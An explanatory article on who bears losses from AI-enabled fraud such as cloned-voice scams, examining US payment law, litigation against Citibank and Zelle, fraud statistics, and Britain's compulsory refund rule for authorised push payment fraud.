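# Who Pays for AI-Enabled Fraud: Payment Rules, Insurance and Liability

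## How fraud losses arise and who can be made to carry them

AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which an artificial intelligence system produces the deception or automates part of the scheme. The system may generate a cloned voice, a video of a celebrity recommending an investment, or thousands of chat messages, each worded for a different target. Most of the rules on who bears the loss are far older than these tools. Payment law, card contracts, insurance policies and the law of negligence together determine whether the victim bears the loss or a bank, merchant, insurer, online platform or technology company must cover it. The rules differ from country to country, and they often depend much more on how the money left the account than on how the criminal deceived the victim.

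### One call and the parties behind it

Suppose a retired woman in Ohio answers the phone and hears her grandson's voice. It says he has had a car accident, is in custody, and needs $8,000 for bail by the end of the day. A criminal has taken a clip of the grandson from a social media video and used voice-cloning software to generate speech that sounds like him. She opens her banking app and sends the money to an account number that a supposed lawyer reads out. Within the hour, someone has moved it out of that account.

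At least six businesses were involved, most of them innocently. The sending bank holds her account and carried out her instruction. The receiving bank opened the account that took the money. Both banks are payment service providers, the legal term for firms, including payment apps, that hold payment accounts or move money for customers. A phone company carried the call, perhaps with a false number on the display, and a platform hosted the video. One AI company, the developer, built the speech model, and another, the deployer, may have sold the cloning service that runs on it. If the caller had asked for gift cards or a card number, a merchant would also have been involved. If she had been a clerk paying from her employer's account, the employer's insurer might have been involved too.

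Whether the grandmother's bank owes her a refund depends first on who gave the payment instruction. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the account holder sends it without the holder's consent. *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems* (Gillette and Walt, 2008) quotes the American statute, which refers to a person "without actual authority to initiate such transfer". *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, explains that British law also depends on consent, which the payer can give in advance. The grandmother did consent, so hers is a case of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal deceives the account holder into sending the payment.

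The same software can also produce an unauthorised payment. The City of London Police, who lead on fraud for British police forces, describe reports in which victims believe that criminals cloned their voices to get past telephone banking security. In such cases the cloned voice fools the bank, and the customer does nothing. Under the traditional rules, that customer has a clear right to a refund, but someone tricked by the same software into making a payment does not. Britain has since narrowed that gap by requiring refunds for most people whom criminals trick into paying.

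### First loss and final loss

The first loss is the loss before any refund or recovery. In the example, it is the grandmother's $8,000. The final loss is the loss each party bears after refunds, recoveries and price changes. If her bank refunds her, the bank bears the $8,000 instead. The bank may have a right of recourse, meaning a right to recover from another party what it has paid to a victim. If it recovers half from the receiving bank, each bank loses $4,000.

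Either bank can pass the loss on to its customers. A bank with two million customers that refunds $10 million a year can recover the money by charging each of them $5 more a year, or by paying slightly less interest on savings. Merchants can do the same by raising prices, and insurers by raising premiums, which also cover the insurers' running costs. Many customers who never received a scam call then bear the final loss.

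It is hard to observe how much of a cost is passed on. Competition limits the amount, because a bank with better fraud controls has lower costs and can undercut its rivals. Lawyers have also debated how costs are passed on in consumer credit. *Optimality and the Cutoff of Defenses Against Financers of Consumer Sales* describes the argument for rules that shielded lenders from buyers' complaints. Defenders of those rules maintained that lower risk meant lower interest rates for sellers and so lower prices for shoppers, while reformers thought that exposing lenders would add little cost. The cost is even harder to see with payment cards. *Private Disordering*, a law article on card fraud, describes fraud as part of the price of taking part in a payment system, and says that the card networks' restrictions on how merchants set prices shield that price from competition.

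Taking five dollars from each of two million people does less harm than taking $8,000 from one pensioner. This is a reason to move losses to banks, which can spread them across their customers, even when the banks could not have prevented them. But spreading losses does not prevent more scam calls, which requires someone able to prevent them to have a reason to spend money on it.

### Why the criminal rarely pays

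The thief owes the money back in any legal system, but the victim can recover it only if the thief can be found and has money within reach. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998), an encyclopedia article on the economics of accident law, lists anonymity and lack of funds among the reasons people who cause harm expect to pay for only a fraction of it.

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), organised groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. Britain's National Assessment Centre found in 2025 that most fraud against British targets has an international element.

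Even the name on the receiving account may not identify the fraudster. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri received an email that seemed to come from a title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. Investigators traced the receiving account to the victim of a different scam, who had been instructed to forward $1 million to Hong Kong.

Quick action can save some of the money. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team worked with banks on 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. But that was about 3% of the total losses reported in the more than one million complaints the FBI received that year. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 22% of organisations recovered at least three quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% the year before.

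### Charging the party that can prevent the loss

Because the criminal is out of reach, either the victim or one of the businesses in the chain has to bear the loss. Economists analyze this choice using the idea of an externality, which is a cost that someone imposes on others without paying for it. A voice-cloning service that never checks whether the speaker agreed collects the same subscription from honest and dishonest customers, and it bears none of the grandmother's $8,000 loss. The same is true of a phone company that carries calls under false numbers and a bank that opens accounts after light checks, as long as neither has to compensate anyone. Each of these businesses can probably prevent some fraud, but none has much financial reason to.

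The standard remedy comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Calabresi took it as given that accident law exists chiefly to hold down the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, so legal responsibility belongs with the "cheapest cost avoider". Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, traces that phrase to a footnote on page 135 of the book. Suppose a $1 check by the receiving bank would stop the same frauds as a $10 check by the phone company. The bank should then bear the loss, whether or not it is to blame, because it will find the $1 check worth buying.

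If bargaining cost nothing, the parties could reach this result without any law, because potential victims would pay whoever could protect them most cheaply. But nobody can negotiate in advance with every phone company, bank and software developer that might be involved in a fraud, so Calabresi argues that courts should assign the loss to the party victims would have paid.

The principle works well when one party's precaution is enough. In the example, several parties could each have reduced the risk. The sending bank could have held an unusual transfer for a day, the phone company could have blocked the false number, the cloning service could have required proof of the speaker's consent, and the grandmother could have hung up and called her grandson. A rule that puts the whole loss on one of them weakens the others' reason to act. Schäfer and Schönenberger make this point about victims,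 who gain nothing financially by being careful if they know they will be fully compensated.

Splitting the loss in fixed shares weakens each party's incentive to prevent fraud. Suppose a precaution costs $60 and reduces expected losses by $100. It is worth taking, but a party that bears half of every loss would save only $50 and so won't take it. If four parties each bear a quarter, none will pay more than $25 to prevent $100 of expected losses.

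Making the shares depend on conduct avoids this, since a party that can avoid paying anything by taking proper care has its full potential bill as a reason to do so. This is harder to administer, because somebody has to define proper care for a bank or a software company and then investigate whether the firm took it. Calabresi thought liability based on fault "absurd". Posner, a judge and a founder of the same field, objects that Calabresi concluded this without examining how the fault system worked in practice, and points to later studies in which negligence liability did reduce accidents, partly through insurance premiums.

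Posner's complaint applies to fraud as well. Which party can prevent a loss most cheaply is a question of fact, and the answer can change. When a familiar voice was good evidence of who was calling, the person answering the phone could screen out most impostors at no cost. Cheap voice cloning has taken away much of that ability, which strengthens the case for considering whether parties further along the chain can prevent the loss more cheaply.

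### How much fraud involves AI

Nobody has a reliable count of AI-enabled fraud. The closest for the United States comes from the FBI, which received 22,364 complaints that mention AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Losses across complaints of all kinds were $20.9 billion. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI figure, and "distress" scams, the FBI's term for calls like the one to the grandmother, account for just over $5 million.

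| Type of complaint, 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance (includes distress calls) | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

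Business email compromise, in the second row, is fraud in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments.

These numbers depend on what complainants wrote. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence, without requiring evidence that anyone used it. If the grandmother never learns that the voice was synthetic, her complaint won't be counted as AI related. The label can also include fraud committed without AI. A victim of a skilled human mimic may blame a deepfake, and a scheme that merely advertised an "AI trading" product could count even if a person typed every message.

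The FBI itself leans towards the view that AI-related losses are undercounted. It takes the gap between $632 million and the $8.6 billion of all investment losses as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. SecureWorld's April 2026 report went further and called the $893 million a floor, which is too strong because some of that sum may involve no AI. The true figure is probably higher, but we cannot tell from the complaints by how much.

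In May 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte forecast that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The forecast covers all fraud losses, not only those involving AI. Deloitte took all 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks, scored each for its exposure to generative AI, and projected growth under several assumptions about how fast criminals would adopt the technology. Its starting point is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for every kind of complaint in 2023. The $40 billion should therefore be compared with the $20.9 billion total rather than the $893 million.

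On that comparison, the forecast has held up so far, since Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year implies about $21.4 billion for 2025. This does not show that AI caused the growth. Deloitte singled out business email compromise as especially exposed and thought AI-assisted email fraud could cost $11.5 billion by 2027 in its "aggressive" scenario. But reported losses from business email compromise rose only from $2.9 billion in 2023 to $3.0 billion in 2025. Losses from investment scams nearly doubled over the same two years and accounted for about half of the total increase.

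British reports of AI-enabled fraud have risen steeply from a tiny base. Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 193 reports that identified AI as an enabler of the fraud in one year and 956 in the next, according to the City of London Police. The police gave the rise as 395% when announcing Report Fraud's 2025–26 assessment, but RUSI quotes a figure of 370% from the same assessment. Losses in these reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. By comparison, APP fraud alone cost British victims just over £450 million in 2024. The British count, like the American one, depends on what victims noticed, and more of them may suspect AI after two years of heavy news coverage of deepfakes.

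None of this matters much for the grandmother's refund, because her bank's duty depends on who sent the payment and would be the same if a human impressionist had made the call. But to claim against an AI company, she would have to show that the voice was synthetic and whose software produced it. A recording of the call, if one exists, may prove neither.

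## A cloned-voice call and a bank transfer in the United States

Suppose Helen, a retired teacher in Albany, New York, answers the phone and hears her son's voice, which a criminal has cloned. In one version, the caller says there is a problem with her bank account. Her son often helps with her online banking, so she reads out her username, her password and the six-digit passcode the bank has just texted her. The criminal logs in and sends himself $9,000. In the other version, the caller says he needs $9,000 for a lawyer by tonight, and Helen logs in and sends it.

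Her bank will normally have to refund nearly all of the money in the first version and will normally owe her nothing in the second.

The difference comes from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which covers electronic payments into and out of consumers' accounts, and from Regulation E, the federal rules that implement it. Assume for now that the $9,000 travels through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bill payments between American banks. The Act plainly covers those transfers. Wire transfers come under other rules, which are much less favourable to Helen.

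### When the caller sends the money

The Act defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts, without actual authority, and that brings the consumer no benefit (National Law Review, *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act*). The criminal's transfer meets all three conditions. But the definition has an exception that seems to fit Helen's case exactly. It excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" a card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

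The exception makes sense for Helen's real son. If she had given him her password to pay her bills and he had taken $9,000, she would bear the loss, because the bank could not know where his permission ended. An impostor never had permission, so the official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. National Law Review describes a court applying that comment to a customer named Green, who had voluntarily given a fraudster his personal and account details. The court distinguished access gained by fraud from access that a customer grants and later withdraws, and let Green's claim go ahead. The case was at an early stage, when courts assume that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true.

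Helen's carelessness with her passcode doesn't reduce her refund. Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article for a Federal Reserve publication, that a bank cannot make a customer bear more of the loss because she was negligent, even if she wrote her PIN on her debit card. The bank also cannot use the account contract to increase her share.

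If the dispute reaches court, the Act requires the bank to prove that Helen authorised the transfer. A log showing that somebody typed the correct passcode does not prove she did, because the criminal typed it.

### What a late report costs

Helen's share of the loss depends on how soon she reports it. Regulation E sets three tiers of liability for a lost or stolen "access device", which can be a code as well as a card.

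| When Helen reports the theft | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of it | $50 |
| Later than that, but within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing an unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for earlier transfers, plus all unauthorised transfers made after the 60 days and before her report |

It would not help the bank to argue that Helen gave her code away and that nobody stole it. When no device was lost or stolen, the customer owes nothing for transfers made up to the sixtieth day.

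Reporting late increases Helen's share of the loss only by money that a prompt report would have saved. If the criminal takes the whole $9,000 during the call and Helen waits three weeks to tell the bank, she still owes only $50. Suppose instead that he takes $5,000 that day, $2,000 a week later, and another $2,000 seventy days after the bank sends her statement. Helen realises what has happened on the evening of the first theft but is too ashamed to report it until after the third. She then owes $50 of the first transfer, $450 of the second and all of the third, for a total of $2,500, and the bank bears the other $6,500.

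The bank can charge her the $2,450 that arises from her delay only if it shows that it would have stopped the later transfers had she reported in time. It must also have given her certain information beforehand, including a summary of her liability and a number to call. Benton adds that banks must extend the deadlines for good reasons, such as a hospital stay or long travel.

People still lose money by missing the 60-day limit. Scripps News' *The 60-day rule bank customers should know to protect their money* (2026) reports on a woman who lost $1,100 this way.

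The rules for handling Helen's complaint are separate from the caps on her liability. NAPSA's *Fraud in Banking System* (2025), a set of training slides for people who work with vulnerable adults, warns against confusing the two. To trigger an investigation, Helen must notify the bank within 60 days of the statement, and a phone call is enough. The bank then generally has ten business days to finish investigating. If it needs longer, it can usually take up to 45 days in all, but it must provisionally return the money in the meantime. A customer who misses the 60-day deadline loses the right to this timetable and the provisional credit, but the caps on her liability still apply.

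### When the customer sends the money

In the second version, Helen's claim fails because the definition requires someone "other than the consumer" to start the transfer, and she started it herself. The comment about access obtained through fraud does not help her either, because it concerns how a thief got into an account, and this criminal never entered hers.

ALFA International, a network of law firms, describes a 2023 case, *Cook v. USAA*, that followed this reasoning. A scammer tricked Cook into transferring money from his account at USAA, a bank that mainly serves military families. The bank declined to investigate and, a year later, rejected his dispute because he had authorised the payments. Cook argued that the bank should have investigated in time, but the court dismissed his claim, holding that a payment he had authorised was not the kind of error a bank must investigate. Illinois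 Lawyer Now concludes from the case that a customer duped by a criminal gets no refund under the Act if she authorised the payment.

The Act can cover some of a victim's losses but not others. In a case that the law firm Orrick (2026) summarised, a credit union customer lost money through electronic transfers and through cash that she withdrew and deposited at machines herself. The court found the transfers unauthorised but held that the Act did not cover losses from her own withdrawals and deposits. It allowed her to continue only with the claim that the credit union had failed to provisionally credit her account within ten business days.

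One reason for drawing the line here is that banks choose how customers log in, so they can reduce the first kind of theft by replacing texted passcodes with something harder to steal. Helen's bank may also see a login from an unfamiliar device in the first version, whereas in the second it sees an instruction she really gave, from her own phone and with her own password.

This distinction also gives banks more reason to improve their logins than to get better at spotting deceived customers. Better logins reduce the refunds a bank pays, while spotting deceived customers mostly saves the customers' money. A criminal with a convincing copy of the son's voice can ask for either a passcode or a payment, so stronger logins may simply lead him to ask for the payment.

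### If the money goes by wire

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs wire transfers. Its drafters had large business payments in mind. If Helen orders a $9,000 wire herself, Article 4A treats the order as hers, even if an imitation of her son's voice tricked her into sending it.

Her position in the passcode version is much worse than under Regulation E. Article 4A generally requires a bank to refund, with interest, an order its customer did not authorise. The bank does not have to refund the order if it can show that it and the customer had agreed on a security procedure, that the procedure was commercially reasonable, and that it followed the procedure and accepted the order in good faith. A judge decides what is commercially reasonable based on the size and frequency of the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered,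 and what similar banks and customers use.

If the bank passes this test, Helen can still shift the loss back to it by proving that the criminal got what he needed from a source outside her control. But he got the passcode from Helen, and under this rule it doesn't matter whether she was at fault. The stolen passcode can therefore cost her $9,000 if the money goes by wire, compared with at most $50 if it goes through the automated clearing house and she reports it promptly.

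A bank is more likely to pass the test if it has good procedures and good records. Shelli Clarkston's *How Banks Can Better Prepare For Wire Fraud Risks* advises banks to document reasonable procedures, follow them consistently, and address payments in which the recipient's name does not match the account number. Article 4A generally lets the receiving bank rely on the number alone, unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. A wire addressed to "Smith & Co., Attorneys" can therefore end up in a stranger's account without making that bank liable.

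Contracts have a similar effect. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, which the bank updated in November 2026 with terms on customers' AI agents, customers agree to be bound by requests in their name "whether or not authorized". This clause applies if Citibank acted in good faith and followed the agreement, and only as far as the law permits. A federal appeals court is now considering how far that is.

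### New York v. Citibank

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Citibank in January 2024 over wires that criminals sent from customers' accounts. The complaint describes ten customers who lost money. It alleges that Citibank locked the accounts of people who reported a theft and made them sign a notarised affidavit at a branch before it would investigate. It also alleges that Citibank often used details from those affidavits to refuse refunds. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

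The legal question is whether the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers any part of such a wire. The National Consumer Law Center's *Strategies to Prevent Payment Fraud* (2025) points out that the Act does not directly exempt wires. It excludes transfers that a bank makes on a consumer's behalf through a service that moves money held at banks and is not designed primarily for consumers. Regulation E interprets this exclusion as an exemption for wires sent over Fedwire (the Federal Reserve's network) and similar systems.

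New York argues that a wire consists of three transfers. When someone orders a $9,000 wire from Helen's account, her bank first takes $9,000 from the account to pay itself for carrying out the order. It then sends $9,000 to another bank over the wire network. Finally, that bank credits the recipient. On this theory, the exclusion removes only the middle transfer from the Act. The first would still be covered as an electronic debit from a consumer's account, so the usual caps and deadlines would apply if it was unauthorised.

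On 21 January 2025, the trial judge, J. Paul Oetken (2025), accepted the theory in *Opinion and Order*, on a question he believed no court had answered before. He relied mainly on the word "transfer", which the exclusion also uses for what a wire service does. A wire service moves money only between banks, and customers have no access to it. Citibank wanted "transfer" to mean the money's whole path from payer to recipient, but Oetken thought this left no clear starting point. If one roommate hands another cash to wire the rent to their landlord, few people would consider the handover to be part of the wire.

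Citibank replied that this reading makes the exclusion unnecessary, because transfers between banks do not involve a consumer's account and the Act would not have covered them anyway. Oetken answered that Congress may have been thinking of a customer who asked for a wire at the counter in 1978, and may have wanted to make sure that the bank's own electronic message stayed outside the Act. He added that legislators sometimes write unnecessary exclusions. That is possible, but courts usually prefer a reading that gives every clause an effect, so this is probably the weakest point in New York's case.

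Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers?* sets out Citibank's other arguments on appeal. One is that in 2010 Congress extended some of the Act's protections to consumers sending money abroad, which would have been pointless if the Act already covered consumer wires. This argument is weakened by the fact that the 2010 law also gave senders new rights, such as price disclosures. Citibank also relies on decades of guidance in which federal regulators placed consumer wires under Article 4A.

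Citibank is also fighting a second part of the ruling. Thieves often move a victim's savings into her current account before wiring out the total, and Oetken held that these internal moves can themselves count as unauthorised transfers. The bank objects that they cause the customer no loss.

The federal appeals court for New York agreed in September 2025 to hear the question before any trial, according to Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025). It heard argument on 6 April 2026, and Perera (2026), in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'*, reported that the judges seemed responsive to Citibank's case. Cozen O'Connor, in *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026), expected a decision before the end of the year, but none appears to have come by early December.

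Federal trial courts in South Carolina and Colorado have followed Oetken, at least in part, but a California court refused to in March 2026, in *Jung v. Discover Bank*. According to Manatt's *Federal Courts Split on Whether the Electronic Funds Transfer Act Applies*, someone posing as a bank representative had persuaded the plaintiff's spouse to complete identity checks, which enabled a $110,000 wire from the couple's account. The court held that the Act does not apply to consumer wires at all. Two federal appeals courts had already treated wires as exempt, although neither had considered the three-transfer theory.

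The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation E, supported New York in 2024. CFPB's *Banks' responsibility for scams* called Citibank's argument incorrect and stated that the Act applies to online wires except for the part between banks. In early 2025, under the Trump administration, the bureau withdrew its court filing, calling it an unsuitable way to advance a "novel and significant interpretation". Most courts have ruled against New York's theory and the panel seemed receptive to Citibank, so a reversal looks more likely than not.

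If New York wins, banks in that court's territory will have to meet Regulation E's investigation deadlines and provisional-credit requirements for stolen wires, and may face triple damages. A win would not help Helen in the second version, although Manatt's reference to liability for "scam-induced" wires could suggest that it would. New York's claim under the Act concerns orders that criminals gave, and an order that Helen gave herself would still be authorised, whichever law applied.

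### The Zelle and PNC lawsuits

People who sent the money themselves need some other legal ground, and they could challenge the design of the payment system. Zelle, a service inside many American banking apps, sends money between accounts quickly. Seven large banks own its operator, Early Warning Services. The CFPB sued the operator and three of those banks in December 2024. The bureau estimated the losses at $870 million, according to Rust (2026) in *Statement for the Record*, for the Consumer Federation of America. It dropped the case in 2025, and James filed her own that August (Fortune, 2025).

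Her suit alleges that Zelle's operator refused to adopt critical safety features and that criminals stole more than $1 billion from consumers as a result. The operator had the case moved to federal court, but a judge there returned it to state court in February 2026 (Hill, 2026, *NY AG's Zelle Fraud Suit Sent Back To State Court*). The American Bankers Association then urged the state court to dismiss it (ABA Banking Journal, 2026, *ABA files amicus brief urging N.Y. Supreme Court to dismiss Zelle lawsuit*).

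On 20 July 2026 Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond denied nearly all of the operator's motion to dismiss. Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026) reports that she found James had sufficiently alleged that the company put growth ahead of safety when it rushed Zelle to market over its banking partners' objections. The operator said it would appeal. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York court refuses to dismiss attorney general's sweeping fraud case* (2026) stresses that the judge considered only whether the complaint was legally adequate. She has not decided whether Zelle was unsafe, whether better features would have prevented the losses, or whether anyone will get money back. Because the suit concerns Zelle's design, it could in principle cover payments that users sent themselves, which the 1978 Act does not cover.

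A customer can also argue that their own bank should have noticed the scam and stepped in. Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old customer of PNC Bank, lost $390,000 in a scheme that involved gold coins and a fake bill for antivirus software. *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026) reports that PNC denies it had any obligation to intervene, and that a state judge has let Maas's lawsuit go forward, which doesn't settle whether PNC will have to pay him.

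Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* describes a similar complaint, from a man who lost nearly $4 million from his family's trusts to a romance scam on social media. He accused Citibank of ignoring red flags, and a federal judge in New York dismissed the suit at an early stage. Maas's case shows that such a claim can survive in at least one state court, but Helen can't rely much on two early rulings on different facts.

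### Whether banks should pay without fault

Congress could settle the matter by changing the definition. In August 2024 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal and Representative Maxine Waters introduced the Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act, which would have extended the 1978 Act to payments that criminals trick customers into sending. It would have made the customer's bank share the cost with the institution that received the money, and it would have ended the exclusion for wire transfers. That Congress ended without passing the bill.

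Under such a law, Helen would get a refund in both versions, and her bank could recover part of it from the bank where the criminal held his account. That would give the receiving bank a reason to vet new accounts and watch the money that arrives in them.

One argument for the change is fairness to people like Helen. Prevention is at least as strong an argument, because a bank that shared these losses would have more reason to hold large first-time payments for a day. At present, such holds annoy honest customers and save the bank almost nothing.

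Federal enforcement could supply some of that pressure instead. According to Rust, the CFPB was taking increasingly assertive steps against scams as recently as a year earlier. The bureau has since pulled back, and much of the work has fallen to the states. The NCLC paper urges states to enforce their consumer protection laws against payment apps, crypto exchanges and crypto kiosk operators.

Banks reply that they did nothing wrong. In the second version, Helen's bank carried out a genuine instruction from its own customer. In *What do banks owe victims of romance scams?*, an American Banker columnist sympathizes with this view, arguing that the bank is not to blame when somebody falls for a romance scam and willingly hands over money. Singleton (2026), in *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, holds that consumer protection law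 should protect people from bad actors. The article responds to a recent case in which a scammer tricked a customer into giving access to his accounts.

Regulation E already requires banks to refund most losses from stolen passcodes, as in the first version of Helen's case, even when the bank did nothing wrong and the customer was careless. Anyone who thinks liability without fault is wrong in principle has to oppose that rule too, and anyone who accepts the rule needs a practical reason for not extending it to payments that customers send themselves.

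A bank that had to insure every $100,000 wire would probably charge for the insurance or refuse some wires. The banks' trade associations have asked the appeals court in the Citibank case not to extend the 1978 Act to wires (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA files amicus brief urging Second Circuit to reject EFTA expansion*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that overhauling how banks offer wires could take substantial time and resources.

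A refund rule for induced payments could also encourage false claims. Zelle calls New York's lawsuit a blueprint for "guaranteed payouts" to criminals. A customer could send $9,000 to an accomplice, claim that a cloned voice had deceived her, and collect a refund. The 1978 Act already excludes transfers that a customer makes with fraudulent intent, but the bank would have to prove that intent, and its records would look the same whether or not she was lying. The rule would therefore need some way to test claims, such as a prompt police report or evidence of the call.

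The remaining worry is that people who expect a refund will take less care, which Britain's compulsory refunds for deceived payers have begun to test. The threat of losing $9,000 probably added little to Helen's care, because she believed she was talking to her son.

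## Britain's compulsory refunds for people tricked into paying

Suppose Helen lived in Leeds instead of Albany and sent £10,000 to a stranger because a scammer using a clone of her son's voice asked her to. Her bank would normally have to refund her within five business days, and the bank that received the money would have to pay half. Britain introduced this rule on 7 October 2024. It gives people tricked into paying much the same protection as people whose accounts are broken into.

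Parliament ordered compulsory refunds in 2023. The Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees Britain's payment networks, wrote the rule for Faster Payments, the network that carries most everyday transfers between British accounts. The Bank of England wrote a similar one for CHAPS, which carries large or urgent payments. Before these rules, many large banks had signed a voluntary code. In 2023 those banks refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, while other firms, excluding TSB, refunded 17%, according to *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned from the consulting firm Frontier Economics. TSB had its own refund guarantee.

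### Who qualifies

The legal definition, which Frontier Economics quotes, covers a transfer to an account the victim does not control, if someone's dishonesty led the victim to pay the wrong person or pay for a false purpose. It refers to deceiving "a consumer", which fits poorly when software makes the payment.

Consumers include individuals, businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of up to €2 million, and charities with an income below £1 million. Both accounts must be in Britain. The rule does not cover payments to crypto exchanges, transfers between a customer's own accounts, payments for unlawful purposes, or ordinary disputes with a trader about quality or delivery. It also excludes transfers between two customers of the same bank, which do not cross the Faster Payments network.

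Helen has 13 months to report the scam. Her bank then has five business days to decide, but it can "stop the clock" while it waits for information, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 1* (2024). The bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, and it may refuse to pay if Helen fell short of the "consumer standard of caution", under which customers should heed warnings, report promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report.

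Banks must pay unless the victim was grossly negligent, according to Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025). Ordinary carelessness is not grounds for refusal. FINTRAIL's *Implications of the new regime* notes that the bank has to prove gross negligence. The bank cannot apply the standard of caution or the excess to a vulnerable customer, meaning someone whose circumstances made it materially harder to resist the scam.

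Refunds are capped at £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after industry pushback, The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime* reports. The Payments Association, a trade body, wanted £30,000. Its non-bank members feared that the rule would force smaller firms out of the country, according to FF News' *The Payments Association Calls on the Newly Appointed Economic Secretary*.

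### Three losses under the rule

The table shows what Helen's bank must do about three payments. It assumes she met the standard of caution and, in the second case, that her bank does not apply the excess.

| Helen's payment | Refund required | Cost to each of the two banks | Helen's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 to another British bank | £10,000, or £9,900 with the full excess | £5,000, or £4,950 | Nothing, or £100 |
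| £120,000 to another British bank | £85,000 | £42,500 | £35,000 |
| £10,000 to a crypto exchange | Nothing | Nothing | £10,000 |

In the second case, Helen's bank may choose to refund more than the £85,000 cap. Firms that had signed the old code refunded an average of 37% of the money above the cap, which would give Helen another £12,950, but some refunded none of it. FF News' *PSR Confirms Its Decision on APP Scams Reimbursement* reported that the regulator expected the cap to cover over 99% of claims, and Frontier found that it did.

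The third case is more common. In a typical crypto investment scam, the criminal persuades the victim to open an account at an exchange, buy cryptocurrency there and send it to him. Helen's bank transfer goes to an account in her own name, and she loses the money at the next step, which does not use a British payment network. She could have a claim if the evidence showed that the criminal controlled the account. The rule also applies if he makes her move the money through her own account at a second British bank before it reaches his account.

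### What happened to losses

Frontier's evaluation, published on 1 July 2026, covers the rule's first year. The consultants collected data from 23 payment firms, which handle 95% of Faster Payments, and held 25 interviews with firms, consumer groups and others. They had no control group, because the rule applied to every firm on the same day, so they compared losses after October 2024 with losses from April to December 2023. They left out the months in between, when firms were already preparing for the rule.

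Victims often take months to discover a scam, so recent figures always look too low. To make the two periods comparable, Frontier dated each scam by when the victim paid and counted only those reported within six months. After adjusting for a yearly summer peak, it found that losses had fallen by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell by a larger percentage, from £181 to £116.

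A fall of this size is very unlikely to be random variation, but other things changed at about the same time. A separate law that lets firms hold suspicious payments for longer took effect on 30 October 2024. The regulator also extended Confirmation of Payee to more firms in 2023 and 2024. This service warns customers if the name they type does not match the account. Frontier thinks the extension mattered little, since the service already covered about 90% of transactions.

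The best evidence that the refund rule played a part comes from differences between firms. Before October 2024, a bank that received stolen money generally paid nothing towards a refund. The rule therefore gave every receiving bank a new reason to look for criminals' accounts, especially the firms with the most incoming fraud, which had the most to lose.

| Change in fraud relative to payments | Five firms with the highest rates before the rule | Five firms with the lowest rates |
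|---|---|---|
| Incoming scam payments | Down 52% to 94% | Down by at most 23%, and no fall at some firms |
| Outgoing scam payments | Down 43% to 88% | Between a 36% fall and a 64% rise |

Some of this pattern would have appeared without the rule. A firm with an exceptionally bad 2023 was likely to do better afterwards, and firms with weak controls still had simple improvements to make. In interviews, however, one firm that had never signed the old code said that the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and it called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". It began holding risky payments and monitoring incoming money, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Firms that had signed the code mostly said they had sped up work they had already planned.

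Those firms may even bear less of the loss from outgoing scams than before. A bank that used to refund £68 of every £100 its customers lost, and bore that cost alone, can now recover half of each refund from the receiving bank, so it pays at most £50 of every £100 lost within the cap.

The two banks rarely get the money back from the criminal. Sending firms recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

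### Who gained and what it cost

The share of scam losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Frontier values the extra refunds at £39 million a year. Victims also avoided £34 million of losses that nobody would have refunded under the old arrangements, so consumers gained £73 million in total. Fraud also fell by £73 million, but the match is a coincidence.

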